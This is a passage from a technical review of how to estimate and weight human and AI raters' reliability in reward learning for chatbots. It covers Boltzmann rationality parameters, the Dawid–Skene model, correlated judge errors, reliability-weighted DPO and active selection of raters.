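The analyst has to fix the scale by convention. Xu and colleagues make the logarithms of the betas sum to zero, which would turn 2.20 and 0.85 into 1.61 and 0.62. Liu, Li and colleagues make the betas themselves sum to 1, which would give 0.72 and 0.28. The choice of scale doesn't affect which option ranks higher, but it matters when a developer weighs reward against something else, such as a penalty for straying too far from the original model's answers.

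The ambiguity in sign is more serious. Reversing the sign of every reward and every beta also leaves the predictions unchanged, so the same choices could come from good raters or from raters who consistently prefer the worse option, as in the earlier example of three annotators. When Liu, Li and colleagues applied their method to real votes about chatbots without constraining the betas, it ranked the chatbots in the normal order in two of five runs and in exactly the reverse order in the other three.

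Making the betas add up to 1 solves this by assuming that most raters are trying to answer properly, though it still allows a few to have negative betas. Xu and colleagues instead require every beta to be positive. Both assumptions seem reasonable for paid annotators, but they can't be confirmed from the raters' choices alone.

Xu and colleagues prove that the scale, the sign and a constant added to every reward are the only ambiguities, as long as at least two options differ in reward. Their proof relies on every rater's choice probabilities for every pair of options, but real annotators see only some of the pairs. A rater with a beta of 1 picks the higher-reward option 90% of the time when the rewards differ by 2.20 and 70% of the time when they differ by 0.85. If one annotator gets easy comparisons, another gets hard ones, and nothing connects the two sets, the analyst can't tell whether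 the annotators differ in rationality or the comparisons differ in difficulty. A reward model can connect the sets because it scores all answers by the same features.

The best estimates are also harder to find when the rewards and betas are both unknown. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, show that the search is well behaved if either the rewards or the betas are held fixed, but not necessarily when both can change. They therefore alternate between small improvements to the rewards and to the betas. Their proof that this reaches the right answer requires a starting point fairly close to it. They also show that having to estimate rationality makes the reward estimates less certain.

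### Estimating beta from one comparison

Freedman and colleagues prove a simple theorem about the case where every rater judges the same pair and the analyst knows which option is better. Let *P* be the probability that a rater picks the worse option. Then

*β × gap = ln( 1/P − 1 )*

Under the Boltzmann formula, the probability that a rater picks the worse of two options is *P = 1/(1 + exp(β × gap))*, where the gap is the difference in reward between them. Rearranging gives *β × gap = ln((1 − P)/P)*. If the analyst knows the gap, dividing *ln((1 − P)/P)* by it gives the rater's beta. If not, *ln((1 − P)/P)* is still useful as a scaled beta, because every rater's estimate is multiplied by the same unknown gap.

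Suppose rater A picks the better option 90% of the time and rater B 70% of the time. Their scaled betas are ln 9 = 2.20 and ln(7/3) = 0.85. If the reward gap between the options is 2, their true betas are 1.10 and 0.42, but A's is still 2.6 times B's.

The analyst has to estimate those percentages from a limited number of answers. After *n* comparisons, the standard error of a scaled beta is roughly *1/√(np(1−p))*, where *p* is the rater's accuracy. If A gets 18 of 20 comparisons right and B gets 14 of 20, the standard errors are 0.75 for A and 0.49 for B. The difference between their scaled betas is 1.35, with a standard error of 0.89, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 3.1. A is probably better, but the analyst can't rule out the opposite. At the same accuracies, each rater would need to make about 35 comparisons before the difference was twice its standard error.

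The best raters' betas are the hardest to measure because those raters make so few mistakes. Rater A has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. That perfect score would need the same Bayesian correction as it does with log-odds weights, which would give A a scaled beta of 3.04.

These calculations assume 20 independent answers about the same pair. People would remember their first answer, so an analyst would need 20 different pairs with similar reward gaps, and finding those requires some knowledge of the rewards.

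Freedman and colleagues tested their procedure on two simulated raters with betas of 0.01 and 1. They ran a random policy for 1,000 steps, estimated both betas, and rescaled them so that the larger estimate was exactly 1. Over 100 simulations, the mean squared error was 0.061, which they consider accurate. A typical error of about 0.25 (the square root of 0.061) is small enough to separate these two raters, one of whom chooses almost at random, but the test doesn't show that the method can separate A from B. The rescaling also helps reduce the error, because it makes the larger estimate exactly right whenever the two raters are ranked correctly.

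In a case study on vaccine trials, Freedman and colleagues treated three kinds of COVID-19 test as raters. They calculated betas of 0.36 for symptom surveys, 1.32 for antigen tests and 2.54 for PCR tests. With a reward gap of 1, these correspond to accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93%. The betas came from published research on how often each test detects an infection, so they reflect a track record rather than inference from choices alone.

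### Calibrating beta on known rewards

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to human feedback in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They gave people a goal and measured how consistently people's feedback served it. This is a track-record method within reward learning, because the analyst knows which choices are right. They used beta to decide how much to trust different kinds of feedback from one person rather than to combine feedback from several people, but it affects the reward estimate in the same way.

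The experiments used a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, where a reward function gives each colour a number of points. They covered three kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, the person steers through the grid. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two routes. In an emergency stop, the person decides when to halt a robot on its planned route.

To calibrate a simulated person, the researchers used four known reward functions and asked for five responses to each. They chose the beta that made those 20 responses most likely, with a separate beta for each kind of feedback. The system then had to infer a new reward function from five responses. The researchers scored the result by regret, which is zero if the inferred rewards lead to behaviour as good as the true rewards would, and one if the behaviour is no better than random.

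When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted beta led to much lower regret than a default beta of 1. It did about as well as the true beta, as expected given that the fitted values were off by only about 0.05 on average.

### Why overestimating beta does more harm

Overestimating beta did much more damage than underestimating it, which Ghosal and colleagues explain with three short proofs. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function fits the feedback at least as well as any other, whatever beta the system assumes. A higher assumed beta makes the system more confident in its conclusions. But if the person does make a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises.

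Suppose A is better than B by 1, but the system considers it equally likely that B is better by 1. The person has a beta of 0.85 and mistakenly picks B. A system that assumes the correct beta still gives A a 30% chance of being better. One that assumes a beta of 5 gives A less than a 1% chance after this single mistake. Assuming a beta of 0.2 would leave that chance at 45%, so the system would learn slowly but wouldn't become confident about something false.

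Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when a good estimate isn't available. A low guess barely worsened the system's behaviour, but it made the estimates of the reward values less accurate. It also did harm when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable and demonstrations were poor, but with the default beta the system treated them as equally trustworthy and asked for the wrong kind.

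A beta shared by several raters will be too high for the careless ones and too low for the careful ones. Lowering it for everyone would make the system more cautious, but the careless raters would keep the same share of influence. Reducing that share requires separate betas.

### Biases that beta cannot absorb

Beta describes random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who undervalued later rewards (myopia), focused on the most intense moments (extremal bias), or misjudged how likely good and bad outcomes were (optimism or pessimism). They fitted a beta to each simulated person as if the mistakes were random.

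For demonstrations, fitting beta helped with myopia and extremal bias. When a simulated person had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default beta, 0.11 with the fitted beta, and 0.05 when the system knew the exact biases. Fitting beta didn't help with optimism. The best-fitting beta for an optimistic person changed a lot from one reward function to another, so a value learned during calibration didn't carry over to the next task. For a myopic person, the best-fitting beta stayed nearly constant.

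Even with a stable beta, the system couldn't identify the true reward function when someone was extremely myopic, because every candidate explained their behaviour about equally well. Fitting beta to myopic people helped substantially with comparisons, though over a narrower range of myopia, but made little difference with emergency stops.

The same limitation would apply to an annotator who always prefers the longer of two chatbot answers. This person's choices are consistent, but a beta can only change how much weight they get and can't remove the preference for length.

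### The seven-person study

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were shown on the screen. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each route spent on each colour.

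The researchers estimated beta from four of the reward functions, used it to infer the fifth from the person's feedback, and repeated this for each function, for 35 trials in total. Compared with a default beta of 1, the fitted beta significantly improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02). It helped even more when the system chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). For comparisons alone, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly.

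This evidence is encouraging but limited. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they contain less independent information than trials from 35 different people would. The null result is the most relevant one to chatbot training, which relies mainly on comparisons. But chatbot comparisons can be much harder than these, so beta could matter more there.

Raters may be harder to calibrate when they judge chatbot replies. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes researchers can get people to adopt a given reward function. It is easy to tell people that red tiles are worth ten points, but much harder to give them an exact standard for a comforting reply. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that future methods should estimate beta without giving people an explicit reward function.

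### Do fitted betas help with real language-model data?

Liu, Li and colleagues ran the most direct test with human raters, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The dataset had 33,000 votes from about 13,000 internet addresses, but the researchers kept only people who had voted at least 50 times. That left 42 people and 4,321 votes, or 13% of the total. Most visitors had voted too rarely for a useful estimate of their beta.

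The study compared separate betas with an equal-beta baseline. Separate betas reduced the mean squared error in predicting votes from 0.1234 to 0.1208, and raised the probability that the model ranked a random win above a random loss from 75.0% to 75.8%. Liu, Li and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the squared error fell by only about 2%, and the reported margins of about ±0.003 are larger than that drop.

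Separate betas helped much more when the researchers sabotaged the votes of up to half the annotators, for example by reversing them or replacing them with random ones. When the sabotage could affect the rankings, separate betas cut the resulting inconsistency to about 30% of its level with equal betas. Nearly all the sabotaged annotators received negative betas, which made them easy to identify. As with forecasters, learned weights seem most valuable when some people are much worse than the rest.

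Liu, Lu and Sun used data from a larger and more varied group, the 1,500 people from 75 countries who rated chatbot answers for the PRISM project and provided 42,306 comparisons. They estimated rationality from traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models, instead of giving each person their own beta. This avoids the problem of having too few ratings from each person, but two people with the same traits get the same beta even if one is careful and the other isn't.

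Rationality was 0.283 higher among people aged 55 to 64 than in the baseline age group, and 0.203 higher among people somewhat familiar with language models. Fluency in English made almost no difference (0.009). The confidence intervals are very narrow, partly because the method treats all 42,306 comparisons as independent, although each person contributed about 28 on average.

The tests on real data had no equal-beta baseline, so these results don't show that separate betas produce a better reward model. A group may also get a low estimate because its members want different things from a chatbot, not because they choose carelessly. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased rationality scores could lead a system to consult some groups less often and miss important perspectives.

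Other recent studies estimate betas for language models that act as judges. Xu and colleagues found that estimating a separate beta for each judge brought rankings closer to human preferences than equal weighting did, on several public benchmarks and a new dataset. The gains were especially clear when the group contained both good and bad judges.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) checked whether inferred reliability matches actual performance. It estimated each AI judge's consistency without human labels, then compared the estimates with how well each judge's rankings of text summaries matched human ratings. The correlation was 0.72, so the judges that looked reliable from their choices alone were usually better. This needn't hold for every group of raters. Xu and colleagues stress that their version of beta measures how well a judge's choices fit the ranking inferred from all the judges, not whether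 those choices are correct.

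## Can agreement with other raters replace a track record?

Estimating a beta for each rater is one way to get weights from judgments alone. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an older and more general method in 1979. Their model assumes that every question has an unobserved true label. It estimates these labels and each rater's error rates together, from who agreed with whom.

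### How the Dawid–Skene model works

Suppose annotators compare two chatbot answers and can reply that the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each annotator then has an error table with a row for each possible truth and a column for each possible reply. Each entry is the probability that the annotator gives that reply given that truth. Someone who avoids taking sides would have high numbers in the "tie" column, and a single beta can't describe this habit.

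The analyst would need the true labels to fill in these tables, and would need the tables to work out the true labels. The model gets around this by alternating between the two:

1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and fill in each rater's error table by counting. Also count how common each label is.
3. Use the tables to calculate how probable each label is for every question.
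4. Go back to step 2, now counting each question in proportion to those probabilities, and stop when the numbers settle.

Here is step 3 for a question with two possible labels, A and B, that are equally likely beforehand. A rater with an accuracy of 0.8 says A, and two raters with accuracies of 0.6 say B. If A is true, these votes have a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. If B is true, the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072. The probability of A is therefore 0.128/(0.128 + 0.072) = 0.64, even though most of the raters said B. In the next round, the first rater gets credit for 0.64 of a right answer on this question, and the other two get 0.36 each.

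The three annotators at the start of the report illustrate the procedure. Two of them agreed on 82 of 100 pairs, and the third agreed with each of them on 58. Measured against the majority vote, the first two look 91% accurate and the third looks 67% accurate. This overstates the third annotator's accuracy, because their vote decides the majority whenever the other two disagree. A second round of estimation gives 90.1% and 61.5%, and a third gives 90.0% and 60.3%, close to the 90% and 60% that reproduce the agreement counts exactly.

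### When raters share a mistake

Multiplying the raters' probabilities in step 3 is valid only if their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, call this assumption conditional independence.

The earlier pair of raters, who are each 80% accurate and always vote alike, violate the Dawid–Skene model's assumption that raters err independently. The third rater in that group is 90% accurate and agrees with the pair on 74% of questions. The model therefore estimates an accuracy of 100% for each member of the pair and 74% for the third rater, who is actually the most accurate of the three. When the pair is wrong and the third rater is right, the model counts an error against the third rater.

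A majority vote would make the same decisions in that group, but in a larger group the model can do worse than a majority vote. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, while two others are right 60% of the time and always vote alike. The estimates then move away from the truth with every round:

| | Each member of the pair | Each independent rater |
|---|---|---|
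| True accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Estimate after round 1 (majority vote) | 85% | 69% |
| Estimate after round 2 | 93% | 59% |
| Estimate after round 3 | 99% | 54% |

A majority vote of these five people would be right 72% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model follows the pair, so it is right only 60% of the time.

Knowing each rater's accuracy isn't enough to combine their labels reliably when their errors are correlated. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an example with three annotators in which a rule that assumes independence assigns almost all the probability to the wrong label, even with the correct accuracy for each annotator. They also prove that adding raters may not help. In some settings, every rater is better than chance, but the whole group sometimes shifts to the wrong label together. A rule that assumes independence counts that agreement as overwhelming evidence, and it keeps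 making a fixed share of errors however many raters are added.

An analyst can try to model the dependence, but can't tell from agreement data alone how much there is. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that if raters' errors can depend on one another in any way, the data can only bound the error rates, not determine them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows how much dependence can matter. If two readers wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker reader also makes all of the better reader's errors, both accept 5%, ten times as many.

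Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine AI models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as the truth and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

*effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)*

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 99.99% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, and the Dawid–Skene model on 70.7%.

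People seem to share fewer errors than these models. Across three datasets, Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI panel. But this test defines the truth as the majority human answer, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

### Tests on questions with known answers

The Dawid–Skene model does better on ordinary crowd work. In *SQUARE*, Sheshadri and Lease tested it on seven public datasets of yes/no judgments with known answers, such as whether a face in a photo is smiling. The model labelled 82.2% of questions correctly on average without using those answers, compared with 79.2% for majority vote.

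It brought no improvement on two of the seven. In one, workers judged which of two events came first, and the majority was already right 93.9% of the time. The other had only 100 questions and about 15 labels per worker, which may be too few to estimate anyone's error table well.

Sheshadri and Lease also tried a pure track-record method, which built each worker's error table only from questions with known answers and then used the tables to label the remaining questions. It was right 80.3% to 80.7% of the time, depending on how many known answers they supplied. On these datasets, agreement was at least as good a basis for weights as a track record. Giving the Dawid–Skene model some of the known answers didn't improve its accuracy.

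A track record mattered much more when the workers were poor. In a second experiment, Sheshadri and Lease replaced the workers' answers with simulated ones and varied the workers' average accuracy:

| Average accuracy of workers | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene, no known answers | Track record on 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 82.2% |
| 65% | 67.2% | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| 75% | 82.4% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
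| 85% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| 95% | 97.8% | 99.9% | 98.8% |

When workers' average accuracy is 55%, many of them are wrong more often than right, and only known answers can show which group to believe. The simulated workers made their mistakes independently, so these figures probably overstate how well the Dawid–Skene model would do with people who make the same mistakes.

*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) reports less favourable results, with majority vote beating most of the more complex models on many real crowd datasets. It focuses on data with many labels per question, where a plain vote already averages out most individual errors. By contrast, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) reports that, with simulated annotators, the Dawid–Skene model recovered the true labels markedly better than majority vote. A simpler vote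 weighted by each annotator's running reliability score barely helped.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) suggests why results vary. If a few experts work among many spammers, the spammers outvote the experts in a majority vote, but the Dawid–Skene model can identify the experts. But if some workers are experts on only one type of question, the model gives them most of the weight on every question and mislabels the other type. Chatbot annotation could easily have this problem, since someone who is good at checking code may be poor at judging medical advice.

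### Scoring forecasters before the outcome

Forecasting offers a good test of agreement, because the outcomes eventually show whether it picked the right people. Wang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, scored forecasters using only other people's forecasts. One of their methods draws a yes or no vote from the other forecasts on a question and uses it in place of the outcome, with a correction for how often such votes are wrong. If they are wrong equally often in both directions, with probability *e*, the corrected score is

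*[ (1 − e) × S(vote) − e × S(opposite) ] / (1 − 2e)*

Here *S(vote)* is the forecaster's Brier score if the vote is right, and *S(opposite)* is the score if the vote is wrong. If a forecaster says 0.8 and votes are wrong 30% of the time, the corrected score is −0.41 after a yes vote and 1.09 after a no vote. When the event happens, 70% of votes are yes, so the average corrected score is 0.7 × (−0.41) + 0.3 × 1.09 = 0.04, the same Brier score the forecaster would have received from the real outcome.

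Wang and colleagues used such scores to select the top tenth of forecasters (or the top ten people, if that was more) and combined their forecasts on each question. Across 14 datasets, the combined forecasts were significantly and consistently more accurate than those from four existing methods that also needed no past outcomes, including the simple average. Five ways of scoring people using their peers' forecasts worked about equally well.

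Peer scoring assumes that the questions are similar and that forecasters' information is independent given the outcome. If everyone relies on the same misleading poll, those who trust it most will get higher scores. Tournament organisers can correct this once questions resolve, and Wang and colleagues suggest using peer scores at the start, before anyone has a track record.

### A test on chatbot preferences

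*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to human feedback on chatbots. Annotators chose the more helpful of two answers or called a tie. The researchers estimated each annotator's error table and each pair's most probable label, then removed the pairs whose most probable label was a tie. An annotator's reliability score is their probability of answering correctly, averaged over the three possible true labels.

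The method also gives each remaining pair a weight in training. The researchers ignore tie votes, weight the other votes by reliability, and calculate the share *P* that favours each answer. The pair's consistency *s* and training weight are

*s = 1 + P₁ log₂ P₁ + P₂ log₂ P₂*

*weight = ½ [ tanh(s/λ) + 1 ]*

With their usual setting of λ = 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 when four equally reliable raters all agree, 0.59 when they split three to one, and 0.50 when they split evenly. The weighting is fairly mild, since even an evenly split pair keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

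Huang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators, with about four annotations per pair. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 pairs. They trained two chatbots, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO, SimPO and IPO, three methods that learn directly from preferences. The next table shows how often the trained chatbot beat a version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, corrected for answer length. The first number in each cell is for equal voting and the second for the new method. Asterisks mark differences the researchers found statistically significant.

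| Dataset and chatbot | DPO | SimPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama | 35.55% → 38.30%* | 60.45% → 63.29%* | 42.04% → 42.94% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | 50.82% → 51.95% | 73.09% → 80.05%* | 54.56% → 55.82%* |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 28.78% → 31.82%* | 28.62% → 40.32%* | 38.72% → 38.78% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | 44.34% → 46.42%* | 31.01% → 38.46%* | 47.56% → 48.19% |

The method improved all 12 of these results, though one by only 0.06 points. Some other scores fell with Qwen. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, the MultiPref results fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with DPO and from 81.3% to 80.9% with IPO. On HelpSteer2, the win rates without the length correction fell by about half a point with both DPO and IPO. The largest gains came from SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had gone badly wrong. Ordinary training had cut Llama's uncorrected win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%,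 and with the new method it reached only 25.6%.

Some of the differences may be luck. When Huang and colleagues raised λ from 2.5 to 3, the weight of a unanimous pair changed only from 0.69 to 0.66, yet Llama's length-corrected win rate with DPO on MultiPref rose from 36.40% to 39.08%. That increase is almost as large as the main improvement in the same setting, from 35.55% to 38.30%. The team lists only one random seed, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ. Luck is unlikely to explain 12 improvements out of 12, but it could account for much of any single improvement.

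### Did the gain come from knowing who was reliable?

An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, suggests that most of the gain came from the Dawid–Skene step. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, the win rate was 37.48% without the pair weights and 35.77% without the reliability estimates. Inferring labels from reliability but weighting every pair equally kept about 70% of the gain.

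However, that step also discards data. The new method labelled 29.0% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12.3% under equal voting, and 31.9% of HelpSteer2 pairs, compared with 11.7%. It therefore trained on 19% fewer MultiPref pairs and 23% fewer HelpSteer2 pairs. Many of the extra ties were probably pairs on which the annotators disagreed, and a developer can find those by counting votes, without estimating anyone's reliability. Removing the reliability estimates in the ablation also removes the extra ties, so the ablation can't separate the effect of the estimates from the effect of discarding those pairs.

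Huang and colleagues ran one filtering control. They dropped the 1,712 of 41,844 annotations (4%) whose raters had described themselves as unconfident or guessing, then trained with standard DPO. This raised the length-corrected win rate from 35.55% to 36.08% and the Arena-Hard result from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of the full method's gain on that benchmark. They report no control that removed the same number of pairs as their method by dropping those with the narrowest raw vote margins. Without that control, the study doesn't show that using reliability estimates works better than removing close votes.

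The HelpSteer2 results also make it doubtful that the gains depend on identifying good raters. That dataset doesn't say who wrote each annotation, so the researchers treated an annotation's position in the list as the rater's identity. Scores differed in level and spread between positions, which suggests that the order isn't random. But a position may still combine annotations from several people, and the method improved most results anyway.

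Even with real identities, some scores were weak evidence about the rater. Most MultiPref annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but a few scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that these low scores came mainly from people who had labelled very few pairs. A three-way error table has six separate probabilities, too many to estimate reliably from a handful of labels. The Bayesian correction for short track records would help here too.

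### Weighting comparisons instead of people

Another approach avoids the problem of short records by giving a weight to each comparison. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, first train a chatbot on all the labels, then look for labels that the trained model strongly contradicts. Each comparison has a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of *p*, the method treats the probability of seeing that label as

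*w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)*

At *w* = 1, the label counts as usual. At ½ it has no effect, and at 0 it counts as a vote for the other answer. The method alternates between updating the weights and updating the chatbot, much as the Dawid–Skene model alternates between labels and error tables. It doesn't need rater identities or several ratings of the same pair.

A single label gives little evidence of its own reliability. Suppose people prefer the better answer 70% of the time, and a label is equally likely to be genuine or reversed. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true preference probabilities would misjudge whether a label was reversed at least 30% of the time. Identifying every reversed label in a large dataset requires preferences so clear that their log-odds grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which means odds of roughly 20,000 to 1 for about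 20,000 comparisons.

In simulations where only clear-cut labels were reversed, the method flagged 95% of the reversed labels and only 0.8% of the others. But it was much less precise in a test with a real language model, where Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 10% to 30% of the labels in 19,852 comparisons and trained a small chatbot on the result. There it flagged only 30% to 31% of the reversed labels and 11% to 13% of the others.

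The chatbot still performed well. The next table shows how often each version beat a chatbot trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels, so 50% means equally good:

| Share of labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Luo and colleagues' method | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

PLC-DPO, a rival method that also corrects individual comparisons, did just as well, although its corrections fell on the reversed labels no more often than chance. Finding the bad labels therefore can't be the only reason these methods work. They may also help by making training less sensitive to any single label.

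The method also handles random reversals better than mistakes with a common cause. In the simulations, its relative error was 0.381 when the reversals were random and 0.526 when they depended on a feature of the comparison. Luo and colleagues warn that the second kind can push the initial model in the wrong direction. If most annotators prefer a confident but false answer, a chatbot trained on their choices will tend to prefer it too, and the method will give less weight to the few annotators who noticed the error.

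## Is the most reliable rater always the best one to ask?

The methods so far weight judgments that people have already given. A developer who is still collecting judgments can also choose whom to ask. Barnett and colleagues found that a less rational rater can be more informative than a more rational one, so the most reliable rater available is not always the best choice.

The most accurate rater isn't necessarily the most useful, as with Budescu and Chen's contribution weights. If answer A is better than answer B, a perfectly rational rater picks A every time, whether the gap is small or large. A Boltzmann-rational rater makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so how often they pick B also shows how close the two answers are.

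The size of a gap matters because a reward model has to rank options that nobody has compared. In Barnett and colleagues' example, a restaurant's reward is a weighted sum of its cleanliness, its spiciness and whether it suits vegans. Knowing that people prefer clean restaurants and spicy food doesn't settle whether they prefer a clean, mild restaurant to a dirty, spicy one.

### A rule for choosing the rater

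Barnett and colleagues' system draws a random pair of restaurants and considers each rater in turn. For each answer the rater might give, it uses the rater's known beta to work out the updated belief about the weights and that belief's expected error. It then averages these errors, using the probability of each answer:

*expected error = P(picks first) × error after "first" + P(picks second) × error after "second"*

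The system asks the rater with the lowest expected error. The researchers tried two measures of error: the squared distance from the true weights, and the log loss, which is lower when the belief gives the true weights a higher probability.

A simple case shows how the choice depends on what the system already knows. Suppose it is trying to learn one gap and considers two values equally likely:

| Possible gaps | Squared error before asking | After one answer, β = 50 | After one answer, β = 1 |
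|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 1 or 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The nearly perfect rater is ideal when the system is uncertain which option is better, and useless once it is certain. Barnett and colleagues found a similar pattern with bell-shaped beliefs. A high beta was best when the belief was centred on zero or very wide, while a beta of about 1 was best for some narrower beliefs that already favoured one option.

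They simulated 21 raters with betas evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and ran the experiment 100 times, with 100 comparisons each time. Their rule produced more accurate beliefs than always asking the most rational rater, choosing raters at random, or always asking the rater with a beta of 1. The most informative beta fell as the answers accumulated.

However, this set-up favoured less rational raters. The weights ranged from −10 to 10, so the gap between two random restaurants had a standard deviation of about 30. With a gap of 30, even a rater with a beta of 0.2 picks the better restaurant 99.8% of the time, and one with a beta of 4 almost never makes a mistake. Choices this consistent can reveal the weights' relative sizes, but not their overall scale. Both measures of error penalise uncertainty about the scale, even though doubling every weight wouldn't change which restaurant to recommend.

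### Why 92% accuracy is best for measuring a gap

Let *d* be the gap and *p* the probability that the rater picks the better option. A small increase in *d* raises *p* by *βp(1 − p)* per unit, and the variance of a single answer is *p(1 − p)*. The information that one answer carries about *d* is the square of that slope divided by the variance:

*I = [βp(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = β²p(1 − p)*

After *n* answers, the estimated gap has a standard error of roughly *1/√(nI)*. A higher beta increases *β²* but reduces *p(1 − p)*, because the rater's choices become more predictable. Setting the derivative with respect to beta to zero gives

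*βd(2p − 1) = 2*

The solution is *βd* ≈ 2.4, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 92%. The best beta is therefore 2.4 divided by the gap. The next table applies the formula to the two raters from the earlier discussion of the Boltzmann model:

| Gap | Best beta | Information per answer, β = 0.85 | Information per answer, β = 2.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
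| 3 | 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.007 |

The more rational rater provides more information per answer for gaps up to about 1.7. At a gap of 3, the less rational rater provides about seven times as much as the more rational one.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the same factor for reward models with many features. They use it to prove that the most rational rater is not always the most informative.

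This optimum applies only to measuring the size of a gap. If the developer just wants to know which of two options is better, a higher beta always helps, because it makes each vote more likely to be right.

### Telling a gap of 3 from a gap of 1

Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the best decision depends on the size of the gap in value between two kinds of paper. A system recommends AI conferences to a PhD student, who values a benchmark paper at 5 and a theory paper at 1. At one conference, 80% of the papers are about applications and 20% are theory. At the other, 20% are about applications and 80% are benchmarks. If the student values an application paper at 8, the first conference is better, with an average value per paper of 6.6 against 5.6. If the student values it at 6, the second is slightly better, with 5.2 against 5.0.

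The system therefore needs to know whether the gap between application and benchmark papers is 3 or 1. It can ask professors to compare the two types. Freedman and colleagues' example includes professors with betas of 50 and 0.01, and the table adds one with a beta of 1:

| Professor's beta | Picks the application paper if the gap is 3 | Picks it if the gap is 1 | Answers needed to identify the gap with 93% accuracy |
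|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | Practically impossible |
| 1 | 95.3% | 73.1% | About 20 |
| 0.01 | 50.75% | 50.25% | About 90,000 |

If the professor whose beta is 1 answers 20 times and picks the benchmark paper at least three times, the system can conclude that the gap is 1. Freedman and colleagues say that asking the professor with a beta of 0.01 is sometimes more informative than asking the one with a beta of 50. This is technically true here but hardly useful, since their experiments lasted only 1,000 steps.

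The problem would also be solved if the system could ask which conference is better on average, because one answer from the professor with a beta of 50 would almost certainly be enough.

### How well does active teacher selection work?

Freedman and colleagues call their method active teacher selection. At each step, the system either recommends a conference or chooses a professor to ask. It plans by simulating possible outcomes several steps ahead. They ran it 25 times on each of 20 versions of the conference problem. It earned the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less, and learned the most accurate values for the papers.

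The main baselines explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, then settled on the conference that looked best. With 100 or 200 steps, they found the best conference about as often as active selection did, but earned less because they spent longer exploring. Another version of the system, which could decide when to ask but got a random professor, usually failed to find the best conference.

These results show that avoiding useless raters helps, but not that less rational raters are valuable. Freedman and colleagues didn't include a baseline that always asked the most rational professor. The baselines that explored first also learned the papers' values from the professor with a beta of 0.01. In the example above, that professor would prefer an application paper worth 8 to a theory paper worth 1 only 51.7% of the time.

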